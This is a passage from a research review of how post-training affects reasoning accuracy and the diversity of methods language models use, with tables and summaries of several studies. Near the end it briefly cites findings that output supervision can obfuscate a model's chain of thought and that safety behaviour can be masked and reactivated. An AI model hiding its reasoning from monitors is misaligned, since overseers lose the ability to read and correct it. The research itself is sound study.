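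where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the model's parameters before and after safety training, and there is a tax if $\Delta_r$ is negative. By this definition, a model that replaced every unfamiliar method with an equally accurate familiar one would pay no tax at all.

The training recipe is also harsher than developers normally use, because it contains only safety examples. R1's scores rose slightly in its last training stage, when DeepSeek mixed safety rewards with rewards for right answers.

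### Safety training that costs less

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as ways to make reasoning models safer. The fine-tuning used three sets of safety examples. The reinforcement learning used only the prompts from one set, STAR-1. The model wrote its own responses, another model scored them, and a penalty limited how much the model changed. In the table, reasoning is the average score on GPQA, MATH and two years of AIME, and safety is the score on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests (1 is best).

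| Safety training | R1-derived 7B: reasoning | R1-derived 7B: safety | Qwen3-8B: reasoning | Qwen3-8B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 0.41 | 59.9 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on SafeChain | 52.7 | 0.25 | 64.7 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 0.59 | 68.1 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 0.66 | 68.5 | 0.58 |

Reinforcement learning did best on both counts, although Qwen3-8B lost about a point on GPQA. Jia and colleagues conclude that it preserves reasoning better than fine-tuning does. But the choice of fine-tuning examples seems to matter more than the choice of method. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 did not reduce average accuracy, and the gap between STAR-1 and R2D-R1 is several times the gap between STAR-1 and reinforcement learning. So safety training can avoid a large loss of accuracy, at least in models of this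 size.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether training had narrowed the reasoning itself. They ran the same chains of thought through the original 7B model, the version fine-tuned on STAR-1 and the version trained with reinforcement learning. They then measured how uncertain each was about the next token at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a solution may change direction. On AIME problems, the uncertainty was 3.12 bits for the original, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after fine-tuning. They link the fine-tuned model's lower uncertainty to worse reasoning, but its AIME scores had not fallen. It may have considered fewer alternatives but not needed the others for these problems.

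*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another remedy in use, which is to freeze the parameters most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. The paper also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. This is hard to reconcile with the DirectRefusal result, unless the damage there came from the fixed wording rather than the brevity.

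### Raters prefer typical text

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF, a form of preference training, substantially reduced the variety of models' responses to a given prompt, though it helped the models handle new kinds of input. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts from 7-billion-parameter models, after fine-tuning and again after RLHF. The tasks were summarising posts and following instructions, so the study provides little evidence about whether RLHF reduces the variety of methods that models use to solve problems.

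For a while, most explanations blamed the training algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of human ratings, choosing pairs in which both responses had the same rating for correctness. They then checked whether the rating for overall helpfulness depended on how probable a base model found the text. It did. In their model of the reward,

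$$r = r_{\text{true}}+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}},$$

$r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Putting this reward into the formula for preference training raises the old probabilities to the power

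$$\gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If α equals β, then γ is 2. Two equally good methods that started at 80% and 20%, or 4 to 1, end at 16 to 1, and the rarer one falls to about 6%. Nobody has to dislike it in particular. (The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole response.)

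This is direct evidence of the pressure that some people expect to eliminate unfamiliar methods, but it concerns how typical the text is, not the reasoning. A base model might find an unfamiliar proof in plain prose more typical than a familiar one in odd notation. Some of the bias towards typical text may also be good judgment. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. It also reports that further training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. That is mildly reassuring, since models now do much of the rating.

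### Which stage removes the variety

The most detailed study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), tracked Olmo 3 through its stages of training. It sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
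|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety in both full versions. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples generated by only two teacher models, which Karouzos and colleagues think explains why it lost so much variety. Preference training had a much larger effect on Instruct than on Think, perhaps because Think had little variety left to lose. Attributing the whole difference between a base model and a finished assistant to human raters therefore overstates their influence, probably by a lot.

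*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety by how surprising each new response is to a reader that has seen the previous ones. In OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model in the family, variety fell after fine-tuning, again after preference training and again after reinforcement learning on checked answers. Both studies found that preference training narrows responses, but their results differ on whether the final reinforcement learning stage does.

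Some of the lost variety was only a variety of mistakes, because a base model gets many problems wrong in many different ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also compared only the correct responses. Among these, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% on a set of short programming problems. Think kept more variety among its correct responses than Instruct, although its fine-tuning had removed more variety overall.

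### Wording, content and method

Even when a model's correct responses become less varied, it may not have lost any methods. In Olmo 3, the wording stayed varied or became more varied, while the content became more similar. For example, Think's stories were more alike than the base model's, though they used a wider range of phrases. On grade-school mathematics, its 16 responses had about as much variety in meaning as 1.3 completely different ones. But Karouzos and colleagues removed the chain of thought before measuring anything, so a model that tried three methods and wrote up one would have counted as using one.

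The usual measure of difference in meaning, which turns each response into a list of numbers and computes the distance between the lists, is also poor at distinguishing methods. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tested this on 100 mathematics problems with many solutions each. They used several measures to pick the two most different solutions to each problem, then had a model judge whether the two used different strategies. They did for 40% of the problems when the pair was picked by distance between whole texts, 27% when it was picked at random, and 53% when it was picked by the paper's own measure. That measure has a model summarise each solution as a list of steps, matches every step of the shorter list to the closest step of the longer one, and averages the distances. A solution that only restates another in more detail therefore scores close to zero.

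(None of the measures could have reached 100%, because many problems had no such pair. In the larger collection that these problems came from, a judge found that all the solutions used essentially one strategy for 58% of the problems.)

That collection was training data, so a model can become narrow just by imitating similar solutions. Ju and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on 100 problems with three different solutions each, and compared it with one trained on 300 problems with a single solution each. The two were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but the model trained on three solutions per problem scored 2.8 points higher on pass@16.

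Programs allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can run them. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) told models only what kind of input a function would receive, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and let them choose what to compute. They counted two programs as different in meaning if the programs gave different outputs on the test inputs. The valid programs from models with preference training varied less in meaning than those from other models, but the preference-trained models wrote so many more valid programs that they still produced more variety in total. If one model writes 20 valid programs, 15 of them distinct, and another writes 80, 40 of them distinct, the second repeats itself more but is more useful because it offers more distinct programs.

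Shypula and colleagues present this as good news, and it is for someone who wants many usable programs. Their other result is more relevant to the question of methods. Preference training, especially by reinforcement learning, was associated with less variety in the structure of programs after the researchers had standardised the variable names. If one program uses a loop and another uses recursion to produce the same outputs, they have the same meaning by the test above, and only the structural measure can distinguish them. This result is the closest these studies come to measuring a loss of methods. It is still indirect evidence, because structure can also vary for trivial reasons, and "valid" here means only that the program ran without errors and returned something.

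### Narrowing without human raters

If human taste were the main cause, training on checked answers should be harmless. The theory also predicts this, because when two correct solutions earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points this out, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves it for a simple case. Suppose the familiar and unfamiliar methods from the earlier example each work half the time. Correct solutions by the unfamiliar method then make up 10% of all attempts. Ideal training on checked answers would remove the wrong attempts and raise that to 20%.

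Real training often does worse. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it a central paradox of the field that training on checked answers frequently raises single-attempt accuracy but lowers pass@k. There are at least two reasons. First, many developers drop the penalty for drifting, as Olmo 3's did, and then nothing in the objective favours keeping two correct methods over keeping one. Second, even if they keep the penalty, a weak one (a small β) may not help. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network can't reproduce the ideal mix of correct answers exactly. When β is small, any gain in the share of correct answers outweighs the loss of variety, so training pushes the model towards the few answers it can produce most reliably.

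Yue and colleagues made the best-known version of this claim in 2025. They found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that training narrows what a model can do and adds little. Other researchers dispute how they counted successes. Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model stayed ahead, so some of the base model's successes after many attempts were probably right answers with bad reasoning.

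Guessing inflates pass@k even more on multiple-choice tests. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so a lower pass@16 may mean only that the model has stopped guessing.

Contest problems with numerical answers are a better test, and some of the losses there are severe. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, studied a method that uses neither raters nor an answer key and instead rewards a model for giving whatever answer most of its attempts gave. They applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Single-attempt accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are the same because the trained model solved five of the problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25. When Zhou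 and colleagues also rewarded attempts whose reasoning differed from the rest and made two smaller changes, single-attempt accuracy reached 20.6% and pass@16 reached 40.9%.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, come closest to showing which methods disappear. They compared models that answer questions about images before and after reinforcement learning on checked answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given up to four. In the geometry examples, the trained model kept setting up equations and making errors, while the original also found simpler approaches based on checking. When counting many objects, the trained model went through them one by one, while the original sometimes used elimination. Variety fell sharply within the first 20 training steps, before the model had seen much data.

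The named strategies come from a few chosen examples, and the measure of variety was the kind of text distance that Ju and colleagues found unreliable. The examples are still informative, because checking and elimination are methods that people use all the time. Training removed them even though no rater had objected to them, because it converged early on another approach that worked.

So a method's absence is not by itself evidence that human raters disliked it. Raters' preference for typical text would also discourage unfamiliar methods, even if training worked perfectly. Measuring that effect would require training the same model on the same problems, once with ratings and once with checked answers, and sorting the correct solutions by method. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues did this.

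### Deleted or masked

Prompting is the easiest way to find out whether a model still has a method that no longer appears in its samples. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Models kept answering California or Texas when asked repeatedly to name a US state. But Claude 4 Sonnet had evidently kept more variety than that, because when it was asked for states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The same kind of prompt could serve as a simple test for lost methods by asking for five ways to solve a problem.

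Further training can also restore variety. Olmo 3's Instruct version started as a copy of the Think version, made after Think's drastic fine-tuning. Training Instruct on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. This is weaker evidence that the original variety survived fine-tuning, because the new examples may have taught it again.

Studies of models' internals mostly suggest that fine-tuning leaves existing mechanisms in place. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning small models usually left an earlier ability intact under a thin "wrapper", and that a little retraining revived it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) examined how a model tracks which object is in which box. Its fine-tuned versions used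 essentially the same circuit as the original, but the circuit worked better. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a form of preference training, to stop a small GPT-2 model from writing toxic text. The model learned to bypass the components that produced such text, and the researchers could switch the behaviour back on.

Wang (2025) argues in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that, conversely, training for reasoning masks a model's earlier safety behaviour. Removing neurons related to reasoning made harmful answers much rarer, while removing random neurons had no effect. But a model that can't reason may simply be worse at giving harmful answers. The better evidence is that light retraining on harmful prompts alone, without example responses, restored safe behaviour and left reasoning intact.

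This evidence suggests that training, at least when it is fairly light, is more likely to mask a behavior than delete it. But none of the evidence concerns correct methods that people find strange. Toxic text and refusals are broad behaviors, while a rare way of proving something might depend on far less of the network and be easier to overwrite. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training outputs to look safe can also change the chain of thought, so a method's absence from the text doesn't prove that the model has stopped using it.

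No published study appears to have tracked a specific unfamiliar method through alignment training. The study of carrying in Olmo 3 tracked the method taught at school, and the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku's less familiar way of adding cover only the finished model.

Researchers could easily start with addition in Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta released both the base model and the assistant made from it. They could switch off the same 28 neurons in each model and check whether accuracy on addition falls by the same amount. Tracking a written strategy through the training stages of Olmo 3 would be a harder test, because raters can see the strategy and give it a lower score.
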